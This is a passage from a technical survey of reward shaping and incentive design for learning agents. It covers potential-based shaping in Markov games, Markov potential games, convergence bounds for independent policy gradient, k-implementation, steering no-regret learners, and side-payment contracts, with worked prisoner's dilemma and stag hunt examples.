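| Shortfall from the best welfare | 0.106 | 1.48 |
| Share of late rounds over capacity | 0% | 100% |
| Rounds to come within 0.001 of the best welfare | not reached in 500 | not reached in 500 |

The paper's text gives different shortfalls, about 0.004 and 0.28, without explaining the discrepancy. Both pairs favour shaping, but by different amounts.

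Each bot is a simple rule that either moves its request a small step in the direction that raises its payoff or jumps to its best response. The paper describes the setting as an "agentic-AI" market, but the bots aren't language models, so the experiment provides no evidence about how language models would respond to such prices.

The comparison is also uneven. A price-only bot maximises $\theta_i \log(1 + p_i)$ minus what it pays, where $\theta_i$ is its private valuation of computing time. The shaped bots' utility replaces that valuation with a reliability term and an energy cost. So the designer has given the shaped bots different aims, which a company can do with bots it trains itself but an open market can't do with other people's bots. The designer also scores both groups with its own welfare measure, which includes the kind of reliability term that only the shaped bots try to increase.

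Smith and colleagues suggest that price-only bots keep exceeding capacity because their utilities don't curve enough to keep the process stable. But each bot's utility, $\theta_i \log(1 + p_i)$, is strictly concave, so its demand falls as the price rises, and at some price total demand fits the capacity. The permanent overload more likely comes from how the price and the requests adjust, or from the noise and changing valuations in the simulation. A fairer test would keep each bot's own valuation, add the price or penalty to it, and measure welfare by the bots' original utilities.

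## Shaping rewards in games that unfold over time

Robots, trading programs and network routers act many times, and each action can change the situation they face next. A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, models this with a set of states. In each round, every agent sees the current state s and chooses an action. The state and everyone's actions determine each agent i's reward $r_i$ and the probability of moving to each possible next state s′. Agent i's policy $\pi_i$ gives its probability of choosing each action in each state.

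A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t rounds away worth $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same reward now. If all the agents follow the policies π from state s, agent i's long-run value is

$$V_i(s, \pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

The policies form a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its long-run value, from any state, by changing its own policy alone.

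### Rewards that cancel out

Learning in such games is slow when rewards come late. A soccer robot rewarded only for goals gets no information about which of its hundreds of earlier moves helped. Engineers therefore add intermediate rewards, but a poorly chosen one can change which behavior earns the most reward overall. A robot rewarded for every touch of the ball may learn to tap it back and forth and never shoot.

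Potential-based reward shaping avoids this problem. The designer gives each state a number ψ(s), the state potential, and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\psi(s') - \psi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from s to s′. If ψ is higher when the ball is nearer the opponents' goal, the robot earns something for moving the ball forward and loses it again when the ball goes back. Ng, Harada and Russell proposed this form for single agents in 1999.

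To see why it is safe, add up the shaping rewards over the first T rounds:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\psi(s_{t+1}) - \psi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\psi(s_T) - \psi(s_0).$$

The terms for the states in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If γ is below 1 and ψ is bounded, the term $\gamma^T\psi(s_T)$ vanishes as T grows. The shaping therefore adds −ψ(s₀) to the return of every policy, and the starting state s₀ doesn't depend on what anyone does.

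With several agents, each can have its own state potential $\psi_i$. When agent i changes its policy, its value changes by exactly as much as it would have without the shaping, so the shaped game has the same equilibria as the original. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) proves this. It also proves a converse, that if a shaping reward that depends on s and s′ lacks the potential-based form, it changes the equilibria of some game. Devlin and Kudenko published a proof that the equilibria stay the same under potential-based shaping while that paper was under review.

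The proof of the converse uses three states. An agent in state 1 can go straight to state 3, where nothing more happens, or go there through state 2. Potential-based shaping gives the same discounted total on both routes. Any other shaping reward gives different totals for some choice of the three states. Suppose shaping adds 4 more to the detour than to the direct route, and the original game gives a reward of 2 for going direct. Shaping then changes the agent's best choice from the direct route to the detour.

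Even given the converse, other forms of shaping may preserve a game's equilibria, and a designer may have good reason to change them. The term αW, which makes cooperation dominant in the prisoner's dilemma when α exceeds 1, isn't potential-based, and a designer adds it to change the equilibria. Potential-based shaping suits a designer who is content with a game's existing equilibria and wants agents to learn faster.

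### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma over and over with γ = 0.9, and the state records what happened in the previous round. The designer sets ψ = 10 after mutual cooperation and ψ = 0 after anything else, including at the start. Each agent then earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 in the round when mutual cooperation begins. Each further round of it costs 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the round that ends it costs 10. An agent's rewards in a single round are:

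| Own action, other's action | No shaping | Shaped, after any other outcome | Shaped, after mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Defect, cooperate | 3 | 3 | −7 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | −9 |

If the agents cooperate forever, the shaping adds 9 immediately and then subtracts 1 each round. The discounted subtractions total 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so the shaping sums to zero. If they cooperate once and then stop, the shaping adds 9 and subtracts 10 a round later, which discounts to 9, so the sum is again zero.

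Permanent defection is therefore still an equilibrium, because an agent facing a permanent defector can't bring about mutual cooperation and so never collects the 9. Conditional cooperation also remains an equilibrium. If both agents cooperate in the first round and after any round in which both cooperated, and defect otherwise, each gets 20 in the long run, while an agent that defects in the first round gets 12.

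The shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents learn. At first, a learner knows little about the future and mostly reacts to immediate rewards. If the other agent is still exploring and cooperates half the time, cooperation earns an average of 1 a round without shaping and defection earns 2. With shaping, cooperation earns 5.5 and defection 2, except after mutual cooperation, when cooperation earns −4.5 and defection −8. To an agent that looks only at the current round, the shaped game is a stag hunt in which cooperating is better if the other agent cooperates with probability above 1/9.

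This early advantage can fade as the agents learn. With or without the shaping, if one agent always cooperates, the other does best in the long run by always defecting, which is worth 30 instead of 20. Cooperation lasts only if the agents also learn to stop cooperating with a defector. As Mguni and colleagues point out, potential-based shaping doesn't guarantee that agents converge to more efficient equilibria.

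A Q-learner keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state and corrects it after every reward. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that potential-based shaping has the same effect on such a learner as raising its initial estimate of every action in state s by ψ(s). A single agent with enough experience overwrites its initial estimates, but in a game those estimates influence the agents' early actions, which changes what each agent learns about the other.

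Lu and colleagues recommend choosing ψ as close as possible to the equilibrium value of each state. A learner then needs to look only one round ahead, because the shaping reward already includes the value of the next state. The choice of 10 above follows this advice. Under conditional cooperation, a state is worth 20 after mutual cooperation and 10 after any other outcome. Subtracting the same constant from ψ in every state doesn't change incentives, so only the difference of 10 matters. But a game with several equilibria has several sets of state values, so the designer must choose which equilibrium to aim for. The designer usually also has to guess the values, since calculating them requires a model of the whole game.

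### Final states and discount factors

If the game can end, ψ has to be zero in every final state. Otherwise the last term, $\gamma^T\psi(s_T)$, remains, and the agents gain by ending the game in a state with a high potential. Suppose the agents play the prisoner's dilemma only once and the designer leaves ψ at 10 after mutual cooperation. Each cooperator then keeps the bonus of 9 and gets 11 in all, compared with 3 for defecting against a cooperator. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, which it was not in the original game.

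The same problem arises when the shaping rewards are real payments and agents can leave. An agent can collect 9 for the first round of mutual cooperation, then quit the platform and keep the money. To preserve the original incentives, the designer has to treat departure as a final state and charge the agent 10 for leaving.

The shaping must also use the same discount factor as the agent. Suppose an agent actually discounts by δ while the designer calculates F with γ. The shaping rewards then add up to

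$$-\psi(s_0) + (\gamma - \delta)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \delta^{t-1}\psi(s_t),$$

so the agent earns or loses something for each round it spends in a state with a high potential. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, permanent mutual cooperation gains 5 from the shaping if δ is 0.8 and loses 10 if δ is 0.95. Lu and colleagues assume one discount factor for all agents. The cancellation also works if agents differ, provided that each agent's shaping uses that agent's own factor. A company knows the discount factor of an agent it trains, but it can only estimate how patient other people's agents are.

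### Difference rewards over time

A difference reward is the shared objective minus the value it would have if the agent had taken a default action. These rewards are less reliable when the game has several rounds. In a one-shot game, the subtracted term depends only on the other agents, so it does not affect the agent's incentives. Over several rounds, it also depends on the current state, which the agent's earlier actions may have influenced.

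Suppose a robot has two rounds. In the first, it can either repair a fixed camera, which then watches a site worth 10 without the robot's help, or walk to a site worth 6 and watch it in the second round. Repairing the camera is better for the shared objective Φ. But once the camera works, Φ is 10 in the second round with or without the robot, so the robot's difference reward is zero. Walking to the other site gives it a reward of 6, so it leaves the camera broken.

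One remedy is to compare whole histories by taking the long-run value of Φ under the agent's policy and subtracting its long-run value if the agent had taken the default action from the start. The subtracted term then depends only on the other agents' policies, but the designer has to simulate the alternative history.

Potential-based difference rewards need only a number for each state. In one version, every agent receives Φ plus potential-based shaping, with $\psi_i(s)$ set to an estimate of what Φ would be in state s without agent i. Like a difference reward, this subtracts what the others would have achieved anyway, but it also adds the discounted estimate for the next state, so an agent gets credit for leaving a better situation behind. With γ = 0.9, the robot earns 9 as soon as it repairs the camera and 10 − 10 = 0 in the next round. Walking to the other site earns nothing in the first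 round and 6 in the second, which is worth 5.4 when discounted to the first round. This version has the same equilibria as giving every agent plain Φ, even if the estimates are poor. Another version starts from difference rewards and adds a state potential to speed up learning, which preserves the equilibria of the difference rewards, including any bad ones.

### Markov potential games

Potential-based shaping preserves the equilibria of any Markov game, but it does not help agents find one if their learning never settles. For that, the game itself needs some structure. A Markov potential game has a function P of the state and the policies such that

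$$V_i(s, \pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(s, \pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = P(s, \pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - P(s, \pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

for every agent i, every state s and every change in agent i's policy, with the others' policies fixed. This is the static definition with long-run values in place of one-round utilities. The state potential ψ has no role in it, and adding potential-based shaping leaves P unchanged.

*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) shows that having a potential game in every state is neither necessary nor sufficient for a Markov game to have this property.

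In their first example, two agents move between states 0 and 1. Agent A gets 2 in every round that starts in state 0, and agent B gets 2 in every round that starts in state 1. The actions don't affect these rewards, so each state's game is trivially a potential game. But the actions do determine the next state. Each agent picks 0 or 1, and the state changes if their picks differ. In state 0, A wants the picks to match and B wants them to differ, so the agents are playing matching pennies over the next state. If both use deterministic policies, one of them can always gain by switching. Leonardos and colleagues prove that every Markov potential game has an equilibrium in deterministic policies, so this game can't be a Markov potential game.

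The repeated prisoner's dilemma also fails, although every round of it is the same exact potential game. To see this, let agent 1 switch between always defecting and always cooperating. Let agent 2 switch between always cooperating and conditional cooperation, which means cooperating at the start and after mutual cooperation and defecting otherwise. With γ = 0.9 and no shaping, a cycle of four switches from unconditional cooperation gives:

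| Switch | Value before | Value after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 starts always defecting | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Agent 2 makes its cooperation conditional | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Agent 1 returns to always cooperating | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Agent 2 returns to always cooperating | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The gains here add up to 27, whereas in an exact potential game they would add up to zero. The game has no ordinal potential either, because such a function would have to rise three times, stay level once and end where it began.

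The failure comes from the nonstrategic component of each agent's reward. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gets 2 more if the other cooperates, but it can't influence whether the other does. Over many rounds it can, because its action in one round affects what the other agent does in later rounds. This influence also makes conditional cooperation possible, so a designer can't simply treat it as a defect.

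Leonardos and colleagues' example in the other direction starts in a state where one agent's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the agents play matching pennies there, so one wins 1 and the other loses 1. In the next round, each agent receives the other's previous reward divided by γ. The winner then loses 1/γ, which is worth 1 after discounting, and the loser gains the same amount. Both agents break even over the two rounds whatever they do, so the conflict doesn't affect their long-run values. Play then moves to a state whose game is a potential game, and returns to the beginning with a probability the agents can't affect. The whole game is a Markov potential game, even though its first state is purely competitive.

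Either of two conditions makes a game with a potential in every state a Markov potential game. The simpler one is that the agents' actions don't affect which state comes next. The long-run value is then a weighted sum of one-round rewards, with weights the agents can't change, so the same weighted sum of one-round potentials is a potential for the whole game. Robots choosing between sites whose values change with the weather would satisfy this condition.

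The other condition allows actions to affect the next state, but requires that no agent can change the long-run total of its own nonstrategic terms by changing its policy. Games in which all agents receive the same reward meet this condition, since they have no such terms. An engineer who writes the rewards can therefore always create a Markov potential game by giving every agent Φ as its reward. In *A Game Theoretic Approach for Coordination of Multiple Dynamic Systems*, Shibl and Gupta (2024) propose designing local rewards for the same purpose and then letting each agent learn independently. They tested this on sensor coverage with only one or two agents.

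*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists another sufficient condition, separable rewards together with transitions that don't depend on the current state. Separable usually means that a reward is the sum of a part that depends on the state and a part that depends on the actions. Under that definition, the condition is not sufficient without further assumptions. If we change the first example so that matching picks always lead to state 0 and differing picks to state 1, the game meets the condition but is still matching pennies. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is another counterexample, because its rewards and next state depend only on the agents' actions.

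### Independent policy gradient

In a Markov potential game, agents can learn an equilibrium without communicating. Under independent policy gradient, each agent treats the others as part of its environment and repeatedly moves its policy a small step in the direction that raises its own long-run value fastest:

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \text{Proj}\left(\pi_i + \eta\,\nabla_{\pi_i} V_i(\pi)\right),$$

where η is the step size and Proj turns the result back into valid probabilities. All agents do this at the same time.

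When only agent i's policy changes, $V_i$ and P change by the same amount, so they have the same slope with respect to $\pi_i$. The agents' separate steps therefore add up to one step uphill on P. The steps must be small, because agents that all jump to their best responses at once can go back and forth forever, as the two robots did.

Leonardos and colleagues prove that if agents know their slopes exactly, they reach a point where none can gain more than ε by changing its policy within

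$$\frac{16\, n\, \gamma\, D^2\, S\, A_{\max}\, P_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\, \varepsilon^2}$$

steps. Here n is the number of agents, S the number of states, $A_{\max}$ the largest number of actions any agent has, and $P_{\max}$ a bound on the potential. The mismatch coefficient D is large if some policy often visits states that the training rarely starts from. If agents estimate their slopes from experience, the number of steps grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$. The theorem guarantees that the agents pass through such a point, but not that the last policies they reach are the best ones.

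The formula has no term exponential in the number of agents, but its constants are very large. For eight agents with four actions each, two states, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it gives about $10^{15}$ steps even with D and $P_{\max}$ set to 1.

Leonardos and colleagues' experiment went much better. Eight agents chose among four facilities. They earned more at crowded facilities, and some facilities gave higher rewards than others. If more than four agents chose the same facility, the game moved to a "distancing" state where every reward was much lower. It returned to the safe state only when no facility had more than two agents. In all ten runs, the agents learned to split evenly between the two best facilities in the safe state and to spread out with two at each facility in the distancing state. The researchers used a step size of 0.0001, thousands of times larger than the theory permits. At 0.001,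 the agents no longer converged consistently.

Later work improves the guarantee. The usual gradient is proportional to how often the agents visit a state, so policies in rarely visited states improve slowly. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) drops that factor and obtains a bound that doesn't explicitly depend on the number of states. It also proves a result for environments too large for a table of values, where agents estimate values with a linear formula instead. Another algorithm in the paper converges both when all agents share one reward and when two agents are exact opponents, and it doesn't require information about which kind of game is being played.

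Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, study agents that multiply each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its estimated value. After some finite time, the number of steps these agents need grows only as 1/ε. The result requires a clear gap δ between each agent's best and second-best actions. It also depends on c, the smallest probability that any agent gives to its best actions during learning. For games with a single state, their bound on the average gain still available to some agent after K steps is

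$$\frac{2P_{\max}}{K}\left(1 + \frac{2\sqrt{n}}{c\,\delta}\right).$$

With two agents, $P_{\max}$ = 1 and δ = 0.1, this bound takes about 1,150 steps to fall to 0.1 if c is 0.5, and about 566,000 steps if c is 0.001. An agent that has almost stopped choosing its best action can therefore take a very long time to return to it.

All of these learners need either exact calculations or a period in which everyone's policy stays fixed while the agents collect data, and deployed agents often have neither. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov $\alpha$-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) analyses agents that each see the state and their own realised cost, and update only the part of their policy that applies to the current state. The game never restarts, and the agents don't observe each other's actions. Earlier work by Maheshwari and colleagues showed that agents with similarly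 limited information eventually converge, but did not bound how long this takes.

The table shows how much longer agents must learn, according to each bound, to halve the gain still available from switching:

| Result | What the agents use | Growth in steps or samples | Factor for halving the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | Exact slopes | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 |
| Leonardos and colleagues | Sampled experience | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | 64 |
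| Ding and colleagues | Exact values | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 |
| Ding and colleagues | Samples and a linear formula | $1/\varepsilon^5$ | 32 |
| Sun and colleagues | Exact values, with a gap between actions | $1/\varepsilon$ | 2 |
| Etesami | Own costs, policies fixed while sampling | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | 16 |
| Etesami | Own costs, continuous updating | $1/\varepsilon^{7.5}$ | about 180 |

Etesami's rates are converted here from bounds on the average gain. They leave out logarithmic factors and some fixed errors that more learning does not remove. One of these errors grows with how strongly a single agent's action affects the next state. His bounds avoid the mismatch coefficient D, which can grow with the number of states.

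These results assume that agents see the full state. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) relaxes this assumption by treating a window of recent history as the state. It requires that the agents' parts of the environment evolve separately and that old observations gradually stop mattering.

None of the guarantees concerns how good the equilibrium is, and Leonardos and colleagues leave the price of anarchy in Markov potential games as an open question.

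### Games that are almost Markov potential games

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Markov $\alpha$-Potential Games* that few realistic games are known to satisfy the exact definition, and that checking whether a given game does is difficult. They therefore allow an error, which they call α. It is written τ below because α already stands for the shaping weight. A game has potential error τ if, whenever one agent changes its policy, the change in its long-run value differs from the change in P by at most τ, and no other function in a broad class gives a smaller bound. With τ = 0, this is the exact definition.

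If a list of policies maximises P from every state, no agent can gain more than τ by changing its own policy. Every Markov game with finitely many states and actions has some τ, so this guarantee is useful only when τ is small. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the gains around the four-switch cycle add up to 27, while the changes in any P add up to zero. The gain from at least one switch must therefore differ from the change in P by at least 27/4, so τ is at least 6.75. This is a third of what an agent gets from permanent mutual cooperation, which is too large for the guarantee to be of much use.

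The error is small when the agents are nearly a team. Suppose each agent's reward is a common reward plus a private part of size at most κ. Guo and colleagues prove that τ is at most $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)^2$. A simpler argument gives a smaller bound. Let P be the long-run value of the common reward. The error is then the change in the long-run value of the private part. That value always lies between −κ/(1 − γ) and κ/(1 − γ), so τ is at most 2κ/(1 − γ). For κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the two bounds are 20 and 2. Guo and colleagues' numerical estimates also grow much more slowly with γ than their formula does.

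Suppose each agent i receives a payoff of $u_i$ + αΦ in every round, and let U be the largest size of any $u_i$. Dividing the payoffs by α gives a near-team in which the agents share the reward Φ and each has a private reward of size at most U/α. The argument used for one-shot games then shows that at every equilibrium of the shaped game, no agent can raise the long-run value of Φ by more than 2U/(α(1 − γ)) by changing its policy alone, where γ is the discount factor. As a discounted average, this bound is 2U/α per round, however patient the agents are.

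Guo and colleagues also study congestion games in which use of the resources affects the next state, as when heavy traffic wears out a road. Their bound on τ falls in proportion to 1/N as the number of agents N grows, because one agent among many has little influence on the next state. But each agent in their model carries 1/N of the traffic, and its rewards shrink at the same rate, so the bound does not improve relative to what an agent earns.

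For other games, they propose calculating an upper bound on τ by linear programming. The method searches for a one-round function whose long-run value tracks every agent's gains as closely as possible. It has one constraint for each of the infinitely many possible changes of policy, so the calculation needs approximation.

Even a small τ can leave learners far from equilibrium. In one of Guo and colleagues' bounds for independent learners, the average gain still available after a very long time is proportional to $N^{1.5}\sqrt{\tau}$. With ten agents and τ = 0.01, this factor is about 3.2, more than 300 times τ, and it is then multiplied by a constant that can also grow with the number of states. Etesami's 2026 results improve on this when P is the long-run value of some one-round function, as it is for a near-team. In that case, the error adds only τ to his bounds.

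Etesami applies the theory to congestion games in which each resource has its own state that evolves separately, such as machines with queues of jobs. An earlier algorithm for these games needed a central computer to find an approximate equilibrium of a large game at every step and had to restart the system repeatedly. In Etesami's version, each agent that sends jobs to the machines learns from its own costs while the system keeps running.

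## What it costs to pay agents whose utilities are known

Agents that learn independently may settle on any equilibrium of a game, including a bad one. A designer who knows all the agents' utilities can remove a bad equilibrium, sometimes without spending anything. In the stag hunt, two stag hunters get 4 each, a hare hunter always gets 3 and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Suppose the designer promises 3.01 to any hunter who hunts stag alone:

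| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 3.01, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 3.01 | 3, 3 |

With this promise, each hunter does better by hunting stag, whatever the other does. Both therefore hunt stag, and since neither hunts it alone, the designer never has to pay. Adding a multiple of welfare to both payoffs can't achieve this, because both hunting hare remains an equilibrium for every shaping weight α.

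### Promises that never come due

Monderer and Tennenholtz call this method k-implementation. The designer may only promise non-negative payments that depend on everyone's actions, and k is the most it has to pay if no agent uses a dominated action. They prove that the lowest cost of implementing a target outcome z is

$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{b_i}\left[\,u_i(b_i, z_{-i}) - u_i(z)\,\right].$$

Each term is the most that agent i could gain by deviating from z while the others play it, and the designer has to pay agent i that amount when z is played. The designer also promises to pay agents who stick to z when others deviate, but these promises cost nothing because the others have no reason to deviate. The price is therefore zero exactly when z is a Nash equilibrium.

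In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gives up 1 by cooperating when the other agent cooperates. To get mutual cooperation, the designer therefore has to pay each agent 1 every time they play, for a total of 2, or slightly more if cooperation is to be strictly better. The externality payment of 2 per cooperator would cost twice as much, but the designer could set it without knowing what a defector gains.

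The designer can also cheaply fix the service example, in which two agents undercut each other's quality for a bonus. When both choose 7, each gets 9 and could get 10 by dropping to 6. The designer can pay each agent slightly over 1 when both choose 7, and promise slightly over 3 to an agent that chooses 7 while the other chooses less. Choosing 7 is then dominant, so the designer pays slightly over 2 in total. If the quality scale went up to 1,000, the total cost would be the same, even though the payments would raise quality from 0 to 1,000.

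Promising more than necessary can be risky. In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 from using the fast provider alone and 4 from using the slow one alone, and sharing a provider halves these payoffs. The designer promises 10 to agent 1 if both choose the fast provider, and 10 to agent 2 if both choose the slow one. Choosing the fast provider is now dominant for agent 1 and choosing the slow one is dominant for agent 2, so they choose different providers and the designer pays nothing.

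However, if both agents choose the fast provider, they collect 16 in total, including the designer's 10, compared with only 10 if they choose different providers. Agents that can make side deals would therefore do better to share the fast provider and split the money. Promising slightly over 1 to agent 1 and slightly over 4 to agent 2 makes the same actions dominant. The agents then have nothing to gain from colluding, because sharing a provider brings them at most about 8 in total.

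The method can fail if the designer doesn't know which game the agents are playing. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example with two possible games that offer the same actions. The designer sees only the actions, so it has to promise the same payments in both games. But the payment for action U must be at least 7 higher than the payment for action D in one game and at least 1 lower in the other, so no payments work for both, however much the designer is willing to spend.

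### Steering agents that learn

Software that learns by trial and error may take a long time to find a dominant action. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the agents are no-regret learners. In each of T rounds, the designer sets a payment to each agent for each outcome, the agents act, and the designer pays. The designer wants the agents to play a chosen equilibrium in nearly every round while the average payment shrinks towards zero.

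Promising a lone stag hunter exactly 3 wouldn't be enough for these learners. If the other hunter hunts hare, stag and hare would both yield 3, so two agents could hunt hare forever without regret. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a small bonus, m, for each round an agent plays its part in the target equilibrium. In the stag hunt, hunting stag then beats hunting hare by at least m, whatever the other hunter does.

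This limits how often a learner can hunt hare. If each hunter's total regret over T rounds is at most r, it can hunt hare in at most r/m rounds. The designer pays each hunter at most m per round in bonuses, plus 3 for each round in which the other hunts hare, so the total is at most

$$mT + \frac{3r}{m}.$$

A small m saves on bonuses but lets the agents take longer to learn. The bound is lowest when $m = \sqrt{3r/T}$. With r equal to the square root of T, which is typical of standard learning methods, it gives:

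| Rounds | Bonus m | Limit on total payment to each hunter | Limit on average payment per round | Limit on share of rounds spent on hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.055 | 110,000 | 0.11 | 1.8% |
| 100 million | 0.017 | 3.5 million | 0.035 | 0.6% |
| 10 billion | 0.0055 | 110 million | 0.011 | 0.2% |

The average payment falls, but the total keeps growing. Zhang and colleagues prove that the same happens for any one-shot game with a pure equilibrium. Their upper bounds on the average payment and the distance from the target both shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds.

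In general, no fixed total budget is enough to steer no-regret learners to a good equilibrium. The proof uses a game with a good and a bad equilibrium, and agents that play the bad one whenever it remains an equilibrium under the designer's offers. When it doesn't, the agents choose an outcome for which the designer pays them more than 1/2 in total. With a budget of B, this can happen at most 2B times, so the agents play the bad equilibrium in all but finitely many rounds. They still count as no-regret learners because their allowed regret grows without limit, while the fixed budget limits how much they can miss out on by staying at the bad equilibrium.

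A designer can steer agents cheaply only towards an equilibrium. If two no-regret learners cooperate in almost every round of the prisoner's dilemma, each could have earned about 3 per round by always defecting. To have no regret, each must therefore average at least about 3 per round. The game gives them only 2, so the designer has to pay each of them about 1 per round indefinitely.

In games with several moves, the cost also depends on what the designer can see. If the designer sees each agent's whole strategy, including what the agent would have done in situations that never arose, the rate is still $T^{-1/4}$. If the designer sees only the moves the agents made, Zhang and colleagues prove that no constant limit on the payment per round is enough for all games.

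The counterexample is a stag hunt with n agents, in which chance decides whether one agent moves alone or all of them move in turn. An agent that moves alone gets 1/2 for choosing hare and 0 for choosing stag. When all move in turn, the game ends as soon as one agent chooses hare, and everyone gets 0. If they all choose stag, each gets 1. The agents can't tell which case they are in.

Suppose everyone currently chooses hare. To attract one agent to stag without also paying it in the good equilibrium, the designer can pay only when that agent chooses stag and a later agent chooses hare. This requires the agent to move first in the group, which happens only 1/n as often as moving alone, so the payment must exceed n/2 to make up for the 1/2 the agent loses when it moves alone. If the designer can raise its largest payment over time, steering works again, but the rate drops to $T^{-1/8}$, so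 halving the limits takes 256 times as many rounds.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the designer knows the game and an upper bound on the agents' regret. A designer without this knowledge would have to infer the agents' utilities from their behaviour while paying them.

### Payments between the agents

Agents can also pay each other, so that the designer needs no money of its own. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, every defector has to pay the other agent 2:

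| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Defect | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

An agent now gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, regardless of what the other does. Cooperation is dominant, and no money changes hands when both cooperate. The payment equals the harm a defector does to a cooperator, so it fully compensates the cooperator.

A designer with authority over the agents can impose this rule. Without that authority, the agents would have to adopt it themselves. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, study agents that make binding promises to pay one another before they play. They find that the outcome is not always efficient, even when everyone knows all the payoffs and making promises costs nothing.

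The rule in the table fails if each agent has to volunteer its own promise. Suppose both agents have promised to pay 2 if they defect. If agent 1 withdraws its promise, agent 2 still cooperates, because its own promise leaves it worse off if it defects. Agent 1 can then defect and get 3 instead of 2.

In this game, other promises do support cooperation, but only weakly. If each agent promises the other 1 for cooperating, mutual cooperation gives each of them 2, and neither can do better by changing its promise or its action. But each agent would also get 2 by defecting while the other cooperates, so it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

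Even this solution disappears if a lone defector gets 3.5 instead of 3, although mutual cooperation is still the best outcome, with a welfare of 4. If agent 2 promises nothing, agent 1 can promise to pay it slightly more than 1 if it cooperates while agent 1 defects. Agent 2 then cooperates, because defecting would earn it only 1, and agent 1 keeps almost 2.5.

This amount is agent 1's solo payoff, the most it can secure when it is the only one making promises. If agent 2 also makes promises, agent 1 can still secure this amount by promising to return whatever agent 2 would pay it, on top of its own offer. Agent 2 can secure its own solo payoff in the same way. The two solo payoffs add up to almost 5, but no outcome has a welfare above 4, so whatever the agents have promised, at least one of them would gain by changing its promises.

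Solo payoffs also affect which existing equilibria survive. *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013) reports Jackson and Wilkie's proof that, with two agents, an equilibrium of the original game survives only if neither agent could get more as the sole promiser. Promises can therefore destroy a good equilibrium. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) cites Jackson and Wilkie's finding that in some games with efficient outcomes, every equilibrium with side payments is inefficient. In the 2025 paper's own model, agents commit to payments over several rounds, and a mediator could run the process and enforce the transfers.

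*Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) builds the payments into the definition of equilibrium. Each agent pays another only if the other sticks to its assigned strategy. The payment must cover what the recipient would gain by deviating, and it can't exceed the most that the payer could lose if the recipient deviated. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 and the other agent loses 2, so any payment between 1 and 2 qualifies. If both agents cooperate and pay each other the same amount, the payments cancel out.

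### Contracts that everyone must accept

When agents make separate promises, one can withdraw its promise and still benefit from the other's. A contract that takes effect only if everyone accepts it removes this incentive. If the contract makes defectors pay 2, an agent gets 2 by signing but only 1 by refusing, because both agents then defect.

Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues apply this idea to Markov games in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024). One agent proposes a contract specifying transfers of reward, and any other agent can veto it. Haupt and colleagues prove that if the agents can observe the full state and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible welfare. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if each agent's plan remains its best choice at every stage of the game,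 so no agent relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out.

This is because the proposer would profit from any improvement. Suppose the agents were heading for an outcome that did not maximize welfare. The proposer could offer a contract that imposes heavy fines for departing from the best outcome and gives every other agent slightly more than it would get without a contract. The others would accept, and the proposer would keep the rest of the gain.

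The result can be very unequal. In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 can propose that defectors pay 2 and that agent 2 also pays agent 1 a fee of 1. Both then cooperate, and agent 1 gets 3 while agent 2 gets 1, no more than it would get from mutual defection. Maximising welfare doesn't rule out the fee, because welfare is 4 with or without it.

The transfers are binding and depend on conditions fixed in advance, so the method works only if someone can check those conditions and nobody can break the contract. Haupt and colleagues show that a richer range of contracts leads to higher welfare even when agents see only part of the state. Contracts also work well among language models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks contracts and mediation as the two most effective of four mechanisms.

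### Sharing as little as possible

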